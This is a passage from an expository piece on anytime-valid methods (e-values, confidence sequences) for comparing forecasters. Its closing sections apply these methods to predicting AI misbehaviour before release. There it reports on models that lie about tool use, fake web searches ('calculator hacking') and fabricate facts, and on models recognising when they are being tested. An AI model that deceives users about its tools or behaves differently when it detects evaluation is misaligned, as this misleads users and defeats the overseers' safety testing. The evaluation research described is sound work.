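Suppose the forecaster who always says 80% has 320 hits in 400 forecasts. Her observed lead over the 50% baseline is 0.09. Since score differences are at most 0.39 in size, c is 0.78, and with λ = 0.43 the running interval is 0.09 ± 0.038. An ordinary 95% interval for a date fixed in advance would be 0.09 ± 0.024. After 80 hits in 100 forecasts, the running interval would be 0.09 ± 0.10, which includes zero.

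The interval adapts to the variance of the score differences through Vₜ. If the differences are small or steady, the guesses are good, so Vₜ grows slowly and the interval is narrow. Choe and Ramdas also give a simpler version that always allows for the largest possible variance, which was usually much wider in their simulations. With a fixed λ, the interval eventually stops narrowing because Vₜ grows roughly in proportion to t. They therefore divide the money among many values of λ, which is the method of mixtures again, and the width then shrinks towards zero.

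Leaving out the unknown mᵢ gives the matching e-process,

Eₜ = exp(λ(d₁ + … + dₜ) − ψ(λ)Vₜ).

Under the weak null, the mᵢ sum to zero or less at every time, so Eₜ never exceeds Lₜ. Eₜ reaches 40 exactly when the lower end of the 95% interval reaches zero. The threshold is 40 rather than 20 because the interval guards against errors in both directions. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the forecaster beats the baseline can use 20.

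The limit on score differences rules out the plain logarithmic score, which is infinite when a forecaster says 100% and is wrong. For yes/no events, Choe and Ramdas solve this by rescaling each difference, much as Henzi and Ziegel do when they divide by M. Forecasts of quantities with no natural limit are harder. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) examines interval forecasts, which are scored by the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 95% interval of 8 to 16 degrees and another gives 9 to 14. If the temperature falls inside both, the scores differ by 3, the difference in widths, which was already known from the forecasts. Only misses add information, so 400 good 95% intervals may include only about 20 informative outcomes.

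### The average then and the average now

An evaluator who rejects the weak null in May has evidence that the forecaster's average lead was positive at some time, but that lead may have disappeared by December. For a claim about the record up to December, the evaluator should report December's interval. She can't narrow it by taking its overlap with earlier intervals, because each interval is for the average lead up to a different date.

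The average up to December can also hide a recent decline. A forecaster who led by 0.10 for 300 forecasts and then trailed by 0.10 for 100 still has an average lead of 0.05. Choe and Ramdas simulate such reversals and stress that their methods describe past performance. Extending the result to next year requires assuming that next year will resemble the record.

### Ten years of baseball

Choe and Ramdas compared five forecasters on all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Two were the website FiveThirtyEight and the betting odds just before each game. The other three were simple methods. One always gave each team a 50% chance, and another relied on each team's share of wins. The third used only the current season's results and was a defensive forecaster, which defeats a bettor by naming a price at which he doesn't want to bet.

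The betting odds beat FiveThirtyEight by 0.0006 to 0.0027 Brier points per game, according to the 95% confidence sequence at the end of the record. The e-value against the weak null that the odds were no better was 2,979. The lead was so small that the interval took about 10,000 games, or four seasons, to stay on one side of zero. In the 2019 World Series, FiveThirtyEight came closer to the outcome in four of the seven games, but the odds had the better average score.

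| Forecaster | How far it trailed the betting odds, in Brier points per game (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.0006 to 0.0027 |
| Share of wins | 0.0060 to 0.0098 |
| Always 50% | 0.0071 to 0.0112 |
| Defensive forecaster | 0.0091 to 0.0139 |

Baseball games are hard to predict, and even the betting odds were only about 0.009 points better than always saying 50%. FiveThirtyEight achieved roughly four-fifths of that improvement. The defensive forecaster is good at avoiding refutation, but it came last, and the confidence sequence shows that it was worse even than the constant 50%.

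### Rain at four airports

Henzi and Ziegel tested forecasts of the chance of rain at the airports of Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich. Each forecast was a statistical correction of the European weather centre's ensemble, which is about 50 model runs with slightly different starting conditions. Isotonic regression assumes little more than that a higher model forecast means more rain. A logistic regression designed for rainfall also uses the spread of the ensemble as a measure of uncertainty, and a simplified version ignores the spread. They fitted the corrections on the first half of the data from 2007 to 2017 and tested them on the second half, which has 1,128 to 1,809 days per airport.

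Choe and Ramdas later applied their weak-null test to the same forecasts. The table shows the evidence that isotonic regression beat the simplified logistic regression at forecasting the next day's rain. The last column gives the p-value from the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard method in economics. This test compares the average score difference with its standard error and allows for correlation between neighbouring forecasts.

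| Airport | E-value, strong null | E-value, weak null | Diebold–Mariano p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 5 billion | over 100 | 0.001% |
| Frankfurt | 160 billion | 1.3 | 2.1% |
| London Heathrow | 15 | 0.3 | 13% |
| Zurich | 30,000 | 6.7 | 0.6% |

The results of testing the two nulls differ most clearly for Frankfurt. The evidence that isotonic regression was better on at least some days is overwhelming, but the weak-null test gave almost no evidence that it was better on average. Isotonic regression did have the lower average Brier score (0.109 against 0.114), and the Diebold–Mariano test, which also concerns the average, gave a p-value of 2.1%. The weak-null e-process probably needed a longer record. When Choe and Ramdas recalculated the strong-null e-values, they got much lower figures for London (1.4) and Zurich (26), but Frankfurt's was again above 100.

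In Brussels, the weak-null test gave sufficient evidence as early as 2012 that isotonic regression was better. The evidence was insufficient from late 2012 to late 2015 and sufficient again from 2016. An evaluator who rejected the weak null in 2012 could not have concluded in 2014 that isotonic regression's average lead was still positive.

The strong-null test can also detect very small advantages. In Brussels, adding the ensemble spread to the logistic regression improved its average Brier score by only 0.001. The Diebold–Mariano p-value was 7%, but the strong-null e-value was about 130. Henzi and Ziegel attribute the difference to the narrower null hypothesis, which holds only if the version without the spread is at least as good every day. The weak-null e-value for the same comparison was 1.1.

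An evaluator can also compare forecasters only in particular situations, if she can recognize those situations before the outcome. The bettor stakes nothing on the other days. Henzi and Ziegel did this for warnings of heavy rain, counting only days when at least one of the two logistic regressions predicted a 50% or higher chance of heavy rain. That left 72 to 116 next-day forecasts per airport. They tested the easiest null to refute, that the simplified version was at least as good under every scoring rule, but found evidence for using the spread only in Brussels, where the e-value was 3,703. At the other three airports, the e-values were below 0.5.

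### The cost in power

A test's power is its chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, the t-test generally had more power than the e-values, even when the bettor could stop as soon as he reached 20. In the 80% example, a test that uses exactly 56 forecasts and allows a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 78% chance of showing that the forecaster's Brier score is better than the baseline's. The bettor has roughly a 60% chance of reaching 20 within 56 forecasts, and needs nearly 80 to match the test.

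The e-values also had less power than the Diebold–Mariano test, and the gap widened for forecasts made two or three steps ahead. If anything, the comparison gave the e-values an advantage, because they only have to refute the strong null, while the t-test and the Diebold–Mariano test are meant to refute the weaker claim about the average.

The stake with the highest growth rate doesn't always give the most power in a short record. When the forecaster's lead was small, bettors who used Henzi and Ziegel's rough guesses reached 20 within 600 forecasts more often than a bettor who knew the true probabilities and maximized his growth rate. Growth rate is a long-run criterion, and 600 forecasts can be too few when the lead is small.

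The e-values lose some power, but they need no assumption that the score differences behave the same way throughout the record. They also remain valid under repeated checks, unlike the Diebold–Mariano test. When Choe and Ramdas ran that test after every outcome on two equally good simulated forecasters, its false-alarm rate passed 5% after about 100 forecasts. In another of their simulations, one forecaster pulled ahead after about 7,300 forecasts, and the anytime-valid p-values then fell nearly as fast as the ordinary ones. The loss of power may therefore hardly matter when the lead is large and the record is long.

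### More than two forecasters

Comparing every pair of 49 forecasters takes 1,176 comparisons, and some pairs would differ significantly by luck alone. In 2011 Peter Hansen and colleagues proposed the model confidence set, a shortlist that contains the best forecasters with a stated probability. A long shortlist means that the record can't yet separate the candidates. Their method assumes a fixed number of outcomes. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a record that is checked repeatedly. With a 90% guarantee, there is at most a 10% chance that the shortlist ever leaves out one of the best forecasters.

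For each forecaster, the null hypothesis is that she is at least as good as all of her rivals. One bettor per rival bets that the rival is better, and the average of the bettors' wealth is an e-process. Testing every forecaster this way requires a correction for the number of tests. A forecaster's corrected e-value is the lowest average e-value of any group of forecasters that includes her. She leaves the 90% shortlist when her corrected e-value reaches 10.

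Suppose three forecasters have e-values of 30, 4 and 1. Among the groups that include the first forecaster, the lowest average e-value is 11.7, from the group of all three, so she leaves the shortlist. For the second forecaster, the lowest average is 2.5, from the pair with e-values of 4 and 1, so she stays.

Averaging over many rivals makes the method conservative. If only one of 48 rivals is clearly better than a forecaster, the bettor who backs that rival needs wealth of about 480 to bring the average to 10.

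"Best" can have three meanings here:

- A forecaster is best in the strong sense if no rival is ever better at any step.
- She is best in the uniformly weak sense if no rival has a better average up to any time.
- She is best at time t if no rival has a better average up to that particular time.

There is always a best forecaster at time t, but there may be none in the strong or uniformly weak sense. Those two senses apply to the whole record, so a forecaster who is ruled out once cannot return to the shortlist. When the comparison is at time t, a forecaster dropped in May may return in December, because the average up to time t changes.

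Arnold and colleagues simulated 49 forecasters with different biases and spreads, only one of which was ideal. After 1,000 outcomes, the 90% shortlist had shrunk to 8.4 forecasters on average, and it never left out the ideal one in 1,000 runs. The older method usually gave shorter lists, but when they applied it repeatedly, it kept the ideal forecaster only about 80% of the time instead of 90%. They then made the ideal forecaster slightly worse than some rivals every seventh day, so that no forecaster was best in the strong sense but the ideal one was still best in the uniformly weak sense. The shortlist for the uniformly weak sense kept the ideal forecaster in every run and ended with about ten forecasters.

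Arnold and colleagues also applied the method to six models that forecast weekly Covid-19 deaths in the United States between June 2020 and March 2024. Two were ensembles, which combine many models' forecasts, and both stayed on the shortlist throughout. One ensemble used only the ten models with the best recent scores, but the test showed no significant difference between it and the other, which used all the models. An epidemiological model called PSI-draft was removed before the naive baseline, which took the latest weekly figure as its central forecast. Arnold and colleagues conclude that PSI-draft was not competitive. However, they used the strong sense of "best", so its removal is strictly evidence only that at least one rival was better in some weeks.

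The wind-gust study used the average up to time t. It compared nine forecasting methods at 166 German weather stations from 2016 to 2023, a period in which the German weather service made three major changes to the underlying weather model. When scores were averaged over all stations, two methods based on neural networks stayed on the shortlist throughout, and the other seven each left for good. Results were less stable at individual stations. Methods that left the shortlist stayed off it at only 56 stations. At 55 others, some methods that had dropped out returned towards the end, and at the remaining 55, at least one method left and returned repeatedly. At the Kiel lighthouse, for example, three methods were off the shortlist for long periods and later became competitive again. An evaluator who tested only once, at the end, might have missed this.

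## What if outcomes arrive late or come in clusters?

So far, the bettor has always known every earlier outcome before placing his next bet. In many records, outcomes arrive late or several at once. An economist who forecasts inflation a year ahead every month makes eleven more forecasts before she can check the first. When a company launches an AI model, an evaluator may learn the outcomes of twenty predictions on the same day. Each bet can still be fair, but multiplying the results of the bets may no longer be valid.

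### The rule for multiplying

In the earlier games, the bettor could multiply his results because each bet had an expected payoff of at most 1 given all the earlier outcomes. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values: Calibration, combination, and applications*, call e-values with this property sequential. They imagine a series of laboratories, each of which ensures that its result is a valid e-value given all the earlier results.

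Independent e-values meet this condition, but independence isn't necessary. Rain tends to persist, so outcomes on successive days are dependent. If a baseline correctly gives a 70% chance of rain after a wet day and 30% after a dry one, a bettor at those odds can't expect a profit on any day, whatever has happened before, so he may multiply his daily results. A baseline that gives 50% every day is wrong given the previous day's weather, even if it rains on exactly half of all days. A bettor can grow his wealth over time against that baseline by betting that each day's weather will match the previous day's.

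An evaluator can combine independent or sequential e-values by multiplying them all together, but Ramdas and Wang warn that this product has a large variance. If three e-values are 10, 10 and 0, their product is 0. She can instead multiply every pair and average the results, which gives about 33, provided that she chose this method beforehand.

### Forecasts that overlap

In a hypothetical place, the weather comes in two-day spells. Days 1 and 2 are either both wet or both dry, as are days 3 and 4, and so on. Each spell has a 50% chance of being wet. Two days ahead, a forecaster always gives rain an 80% chance, and the baseline always gives it 50%. The forecast for day 2 is made before day 1's weather is known, so 50% is the right probability. The same is true of all the other days.

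With the usual 60% stake, the factor for each day is 1.6 if it is wet and 0.4 if it is dry. Multiplying the daily factors gives 2.56 for a wet spell and 0.16 for a dry one, which average 1.36. After ten spells the expected product is about 22, even though the baseline is right. The product has about a 15% chance of ever reaching 20, compared with 3.7% for independent days. No real bettor could have earned this money, because he would have had to stake 60% of his wealth on day 2 before knowing what he had won on day 1.

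The remedy is to split the money equally between two bettors. One bets on odd days and the other on even days, so each knows the result of his last bet before he places the next. If outcomes arrive h steps after the forecasts, h bettors take turns, and their total wealth is the average of h separate products. This average is an e-value on any date fixed in advance.

The average is not an e-process, however. Suppose an evaluator stops after day 1 if it is dry, but waits for day 2 if day 1 is wet. In the dry case, the bettors have multiplied their money by 0.4 and 1, which averages 0.7. In the wet case, both have multiplied it by 1.6. Her expected result is 1.15, above the limit of 1 for an e-process, because she used day 1's weather to predict the outcome of a bet that was still open. Henzi and Ziegel prove that the average remains an e-value if she can stop betting whenever she likes but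 must let the open bets settle before she reads the result. In the dry case both bettors then end with 0.4, and the expected result is 1.

An evaluator who wants to reject the baseline before open bets settle needs a stricter threshold. Henzi and Ziegel require the average to be so high that it would stay above 20 even if every open bet lost. At a 60% stake, a lost bet leaves 40% of the money, so the threshold becomes 20/0.4 = 50. The threshold doesn't rise with h, because no bettor has more than one bet open at a time. But Grob and colleagues warn that this correction can be very conservative if a single bet can lose nearly everything. For example, a bettor who uses the curve 2z on PITs would lose all his money at a PIT of 0, so an evaluator could never reject while one of his bets was open.

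For their inflation forecasts, Grob and colleagues instead use a rule from Arnold and colleagues. The rule averages the highest wealth each bettor has reached and, for forecasts h steps ahead, multiplies the threshold by e ln h, where e is about 2.718. A threshold of 20 becomes about 60 for forecasts three steps ahead and 135 for twelve. Each bettor's peak gives an anytime-valid p-value, and the extra factor keeps the test valid however these p-values depend on one another.

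### What the delay costs

The test takes longer both because the threshold is stricter and because each bettor can use only one forecast in every h. If a forecaster says 80% and is right 80% of the time, a bettor needs about 20 bets to reach 50. Forecasts three steps ahead therefore require about 60 forecasts instead of 16. Monthly forecasts a year ahead require about 240, or twenty years of data. Grob and colleagues had at most 175 forecasts for the euro area, so each of their twelve bettors on year-ahead inflation had fewer than 15 outcomes.

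Henzi and Ziegel's rain forecasts for Zurich show the same loss. The table compares logistic regression with and without the ensemble spread. If bets were equally informative at every lag, dividing the record among h bettors would reduce an e-value of 61.7 to its h-th root, because each bettor would have 1/h of the bets.

| Days ahead | Lead in average Brier score | E-value | h-th root of 61.7 | Diebold–Mariano p-value |
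|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.003 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.002 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 0.003 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.02% |

The lead hardly changes, and the Diebold–Mariano test, which uses the whole record at once, gives strong evidence at every lag. Most of the fall in the e-value therefore seems to come from dividing up the record.

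### Evidence based on different information

The bettors on odd and even days illustrate a more general problem. Each bettor's wealth is an e-process for an evaluator who sees only that bettor's bets and their outcomes, but the real evaluator sees the bets and outcomes of both.

Choe and Ramdas describe a portfolio manager who wants to know whether days of high volatility occur at random. One test is good at detecting that such days tend to follow one another but can't detect a sudden change in how often they occur. Another test is good at detecting the change but not the tendency, so the manager wants to average the two. The average is an e-value on a date fixed in advance. But the second test is valid only if the manager bases the decision to stop solely on its summaries of the data, while the first test requires the raw data, so there is no single set of information on which both are e-processes.

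When Choe and Ramdas stopped the second test at five zeros in a row, it averaged 1.39. The first test averaged 0.25 under the same rule, so the mean of the two was only about 0.8. The mean stayed below 1 by luck, and another stopping rule could push it above 1.

Choe and Ramdas solve this by applying an adjuster, a function that discounts a bettor's peak wealth, to the test with less information before averaging. They prove that, in a formal sense, only adjusters work for arbitrary e-processes, and they list lagged forecasts among the applications. With their default adjuster, though, a bettor's wealth has to peak at nearly 1,000 for the adjusted value to reach 20, so an evaluator who only wants to reject the baseline is usually better off with a stricter threshold.

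### Twenty outcomes with one cause

Suppose twenty yes/no behaviours of a new AI model become known together. The forecaster gave her predicted outcome an 80% chance each time, the baseline gave it 50%, and she was right about all twenty. Multiplying the twenty factors of 0.8/0.5 gives 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000.

But if a single feature of the model's training determines all twenty behaviours, they amount to one outcome. If the baseline's 50% is right for each behaviour, she has a 50% chance of being right about all twenty. The product then has an expected value of about 6,000, but an e-value's expected value can be at most 1.

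The average of the twenty factors is 1.6. It is an e-value no matter how the behaviours depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is always the average of the expected values. A weighted average is also valid if the evaluator chooses the weights beforehand.

Vovk and Wang prove that a rule that treats all the e-values alike cannot safely give more than their average, except when it gives 1 or less. For example, twenty e-values might all be 1.6 with probability 62.5% and all be 0 otherwise, so that each has an expected value of 1. A rule that turned twenty values of 1.6 into 2 would have an expected value of at least 0.625 × 2 = 1.25, so its result would not be an e-value. According to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020), the opposite is true of p-values, which are easy to combine when they are independent and difficult to combine when they may depend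 on each other in any way.

Averaging wastes much of the evidence if the behaviours are independent. With sixteen hits in twenty, averaging gives 1.36, while multiplying gives 47. If the forecaster is right about 80% of the time on independent behaviours, a bettor who averages within each cluster of twenty and multiplies across clusters needs about ten clusters to reach 20. That is about 200 outcomes, when 16 would have been enough if the bettor had multiplied after each one.

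He could shorten the wait by staking more. With twenty independent behaviours, he is almost certain to win some of his bets, so he could stake everything and reach 20 after six or seven clusters. But if the behaviours share a cause, staking everything would give him a 20% chance of losing all his money in each cluster. The safe stake depends on how closely the behaviours are connected, which he may not know.

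### Modelling the dependence

The 12,000 is a valid e-value against a narrower null hypothesis, that the baseline's 50% is right and the behaviours are independent. Rejecting this hypothesis may show only that the behaviours share a cause.

An evaluator who knows more about the causes can do better than a simple average. If ten behaviours depend on one cause and ten on another, and the two causes are independent, she can average within each group and multiply the two averages. Twenty hits then give 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56. The null hypothesis now includes the independence of the two causes, so she needs a good reason to believe it.

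If there are many clusters, she can estimate the effect of the dependence from the data. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) counts each cluster as one observation and updates the evidence only when the cluster is complete. Outcomes within a cluster may depend on one another in any way, and clusters may differ in size.

Suppose she wants to test whether a forecaster's average lead is zero. With G clusters of equal size, she calculates the average lead in each cluster, then divides the mean of these averages by its standard error. The standard error comes from the spread between clusters, so dependence within them can't make it misleadingly small. If Q is the square of this ratio, the evidence is

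E = √(φ/(φ + G)) × [(1 + Q/(G − 1)) / (1 + φQ/((φ + G)(G − 1)))]^(G/2).

The constant φ determines the number of clusters at which the test is most sensitive, and she has to choose it before monitoring begins. With φ = 5 and 50 clusters, the 95% confidence sequence extends 3.17 standard errors on either side of the mean, compared with 2.01 for an ordinary interval calculated on a date fixed in advance. With seven clusters, E can't exceed 14, however consistent the record is, so she can't reject at the 5% level until the eighth cluster.

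Lindon's method assumes that the clusters are independent and come from the same distribution. This assumption is much stricter than the rule for multiplying, and a forecaster whose true lead changes over time would violate it. If the cluster averages are normally distributed, E is an exact e-value. Otherwise the guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that it limits the false-alarm rate when monitoring starts after a large number of clusters. Lindon advises against starting with very few.

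Lindon also compares averaging with a joint test of several outcomes. Suppose the forecaster leads by 0.3 standard deviations on one behaviour and has no lead on another, and her score differences on the two correlate at 0.8 across clusters. The logarithm of the joint evidence eventually grows about 2.6 times as fast as that of the average, because the joint test uses the second behaviour to estimate how much of the variation in the first is shared noise. But a joint test of twenty behaviours gives no evidence until the 21st cluster.

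Correcting for clusters does not protect against false alarms from repeated looks. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, tested Lindon's method on simulated surveys in which people choose between invented political candidates. Each respondent made two choices between two candidates, and the four resulting rows of data formed a cluster. In 1,000 simulations in which respondents chose at random, the researchers checked the results after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. An ordinary test with cluster-robust standard errors gave a false alarm in about 35% of runs when it tested the effect of a candidate coming from one region, and in 38% when it tested three regions together. Lindon's method stayed below 5% in both cases.

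When the simulated effects were real and of moderate size, the method often saved more than 25% of the planned sample on average. But the clusters were small, and the first look included 100 of them. A forecaster's record may have only ten clusters of twenty outcomes each, and these simulations provide little evidence of how the method would perform on such a record.

### One overall verdict or one for each category

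An evaluator may also divide outcomes into categories, or strata, such as coding tasks, languages or types of harm. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) examines how requiring a guarantee for each stratum affects a comparison of two systems. For a single overall verdict, the evaluator can draw each new test case from the strata in proportion to their importance and keep one confidence sequence for the pooled results. For separate verdicts, she needs a confidence sequence for each of the J strata, each with only 1/J of the permitted error rate. If she then adds these up to get an overall verdict, the interval is at least √J times as wide as the pooled one in a simple case with equally important, equally variable strata, so the verdict takes at least J times as long.

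In Hait's simulation with four strata, the pooled method needed a median of 965 test cases to detect the better system, or 765 when it sampled more from the strata with larger typical differences and reweighted the results. With a separate sequence for each stratum, the lowest median was 4,520 cases. Hait notes that a 2024 method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark combines evidence across strata more efficiently, so the gap is partly due to requiring separate guarantees rather than to stratified sampling itself.

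An evaluator who wants to claim only that one system is better under all of several weightings of the strata can test each weighting at the full 5% level. If the claim is false, the system fails to lead under at least one weighting, and the test for that weighting has at most a 5% chance of wrongly finding that it leads.

Pooling doesn't help when outcomes share a cause. Hait assumes that the expected result of each new test case depends only on its stratum, whatever the earlier results were. If twenty behaviours share a cause, the first result reveals the other nineteen, so the evaluator has to treat all twenty as a single observation.

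## How have predictions of AI model behaviour been tested so far?

Developers test AI models before release, but users then use them in far more varied situations than any set of tests covers. Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (published by the research organisation GovAI in April 2024) proposes "prediction evaluations", which measure how well people understand a model by asking them to predict test results they haven't seen. The predictor, perhaps the developer's own testing team, receives the results of some initial tests and predicts how the model will do on different ones. A judge then grades the predictions against the actual results.

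In Chan's main example, a regulator builds new tests with more varied inputs than the developer's own. The regulator describes the tests to the developer without letting it run them, then asks for a yes-or-no prediction of whether the model will succeed at each task. If the developer is right only about half the time, the regulator could require more testing or block the release. Chan also suggests using a control group as a baseline, one that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

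Chan worries that a regulator who penalises underestimates of a model's capabilities more heavily than overestimates will teach developers to overestimate. A proper scoring rule would remove that incentive, but only if developers stated probabilities instead of answering yes or no. Chan is also unsure whether grading predictions is worth the effort. A developer who doubts that the initial tests are representative could just run more tests, and if everyone predicts about equally badly, grading individual predictors reveals little.

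### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tested predictions of its own models' behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from real ChatGPT conversations with the current model. They pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another AI model, the grader, labels these replies using fixed instructions for each type of misbehaviour. The share it labels as misbehaviour is the forecast of the rate after release. Once the new model is in use, the same grader labels its real replies, which gives the outcome.

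The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine mostly concern deception, such as lying about the results of a web search. It covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4. The study leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

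One reason to use real conversations is that models often recognise tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports 5.1% for simulated conversations.

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

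- The simulation predicts misbehaviour rates better than the baseline "the same rate as the previous model".
- It predicts them better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use adversarial prompts, meaning real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. To turn those test results into forecasts, the researchers fitted a curve for each category to the results and actual rates of the three earlier models. Such tests exist for only nine categories.
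- No new type of misaligned behaviour appears in more than about 0.003% of replies.

For the two comparisons, they used the logarithmic score. If a share k of replies shows the misbehaviour and the forecast was p, the score is

−k ln p − (1 − k) ln(1 − p),

and lower is better. They averaged the score differences over the categories and tested the average with a sign-flip test. If neither forecast has an advantage, each category's difference is assumed to be equally likely to favour either one. Nine categories allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one. The test treats the signs as independent, although categories such as hate and harassment may well share causes.

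### How good the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting whether the rate would rise or fall. In the nine categories with adversarial tests, over three releases, it was right in 20 of 27 cases, and the adversarial prompts were right in 16. Among the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the adversarial prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the adversarial prompts' six misses in these 13 cases were for extremism, where no model failed any of the tests, so the prompts predicted no change.

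Only four of those 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the other nine are from retrospective analyses of earlier releases. A bettor also couldn't have bet on just those 13, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5.

Over all 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcomes, though, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

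The registered test also did not support the claim that the simulation beats this baseline. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.66. The table shows some of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. In the last column, a positive number means the simulation did better.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate (the baseline) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate | Score difference per 100,000 replies |
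|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | +97.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | +6.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | +1.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | +1.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | −7.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | −57.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | −99.6 |
| All 20 categories | | | | −64.6 |

Three categories dominate the total. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which is the kind of warning a developer wants. Its poor predictions about fabricated facts cancelled that gain, and without that category it would have been ahead. Rare misbehaviours hardly affect the logarithmic score, even when the forecast is wrong by a large factor. Williams and colleagues say they care more about relative errors than absolute ones, but they chose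 the logarithmic score because it suits statistical tests.

The largest miss was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. To find the cause, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They concluded that most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one, and that with a perfect copy of the environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the software that generated the replies and have since changed it. This explanation is plausible, but only forecasts for later models can confirm that the change solved the problem.

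The simulation scored better than the adversarial prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 4.7% (24 of the 512 combinations).

The researchers assumed that there were at most ten new types of misbehaviour and that their audit would detect any type appearing at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of replies would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance of missing at least one of ten such types is then at most 5%. As predicted, the audit found no new types.

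The weak point is the assumption that the audit notices every behaviour that occurs ten times. The main evidence for this is that the audit would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common. The prediction also does no better than a baseline that expects the new model to behave like the old one, because both predict the same thing.

### What the researchers had fixed beforehand

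OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered", but according to the paper's appendix, the researchers registered forecasts twice. They registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The categories, scoring rule, tests and measurement period (the second and third weeks after release) stayed the same. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

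They then found two mistakes, both of which favoured the simulation. One made the forecasts from adversarial prompts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They corrected both after seeing the outcomes, and acknowledge that the final comparison with adversarial prompts is therefore not confirmatory.

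The table gives the results at each stage, as Williams and colleagues report them. The e-values come from the conversion 1/(2√p).

| Forecasts and corrections | Against the previous rate: categories won | p-value | e-value | Against adversarial prompts: categories won | p-value | e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 64% | 0.6 | 7 of 9 | 13% | 1.4 |
| April 20, after release but before anyone looked at the outcomes | 12 of 20 | 20% | 1.1 | 8 of 9 | 0.6% | 6.5 |
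| Final, corrected with the outcomes known | 11 of 20 | 66% | 0.6 | 6 of 9 | 4.7% | 2.3 |

The April forecasts can still count as fixed beforehand for a bet, because the team didn't know the outcomes. But outsiders have to take the team's word for that, and forecasts made after a release can't inform the decision to release. The e-value of 6.5 also comes from a comparison with a baseline that contained a mistake. Since all three rows use the same outcomes, an evaluator can't multiply their e-values or pick the largest.

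Even if we accept the final figures, one release adds little to a running test. A bettor would have only 0.6 against the previous-rate baseline and 2.3 against the adversarial prompts, far below the threshold of 20. Three more releases with the same result would take the bettor past the threshold against the adversarial prompts. The 700,000 conversations make each measured rate more precise, but they still provide evidence about only one release.

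The measured rates also depend on which weeks were chosen. In the median category, rates varied more within a single model's period of use than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation.

The record was interrupted in July, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) didn't grade the forecasts for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had changed the simulation too much for them to be comparable with the measured rates. The system card does forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It also reports a median error of a factor of only 1.2, but that figure comes from replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, so it measures how realistic the simulation is, not how well it predicts the behaviour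 of a model that nobody has used yet.

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. An outsider could therefore start a record with public data, though the forecasts would be less accurate.

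### Behaviours too rare to observe

OpenAI estimates that its simulation can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Such behaviours still matter when a model answers billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts these behaviours by extrapolating from small samples.

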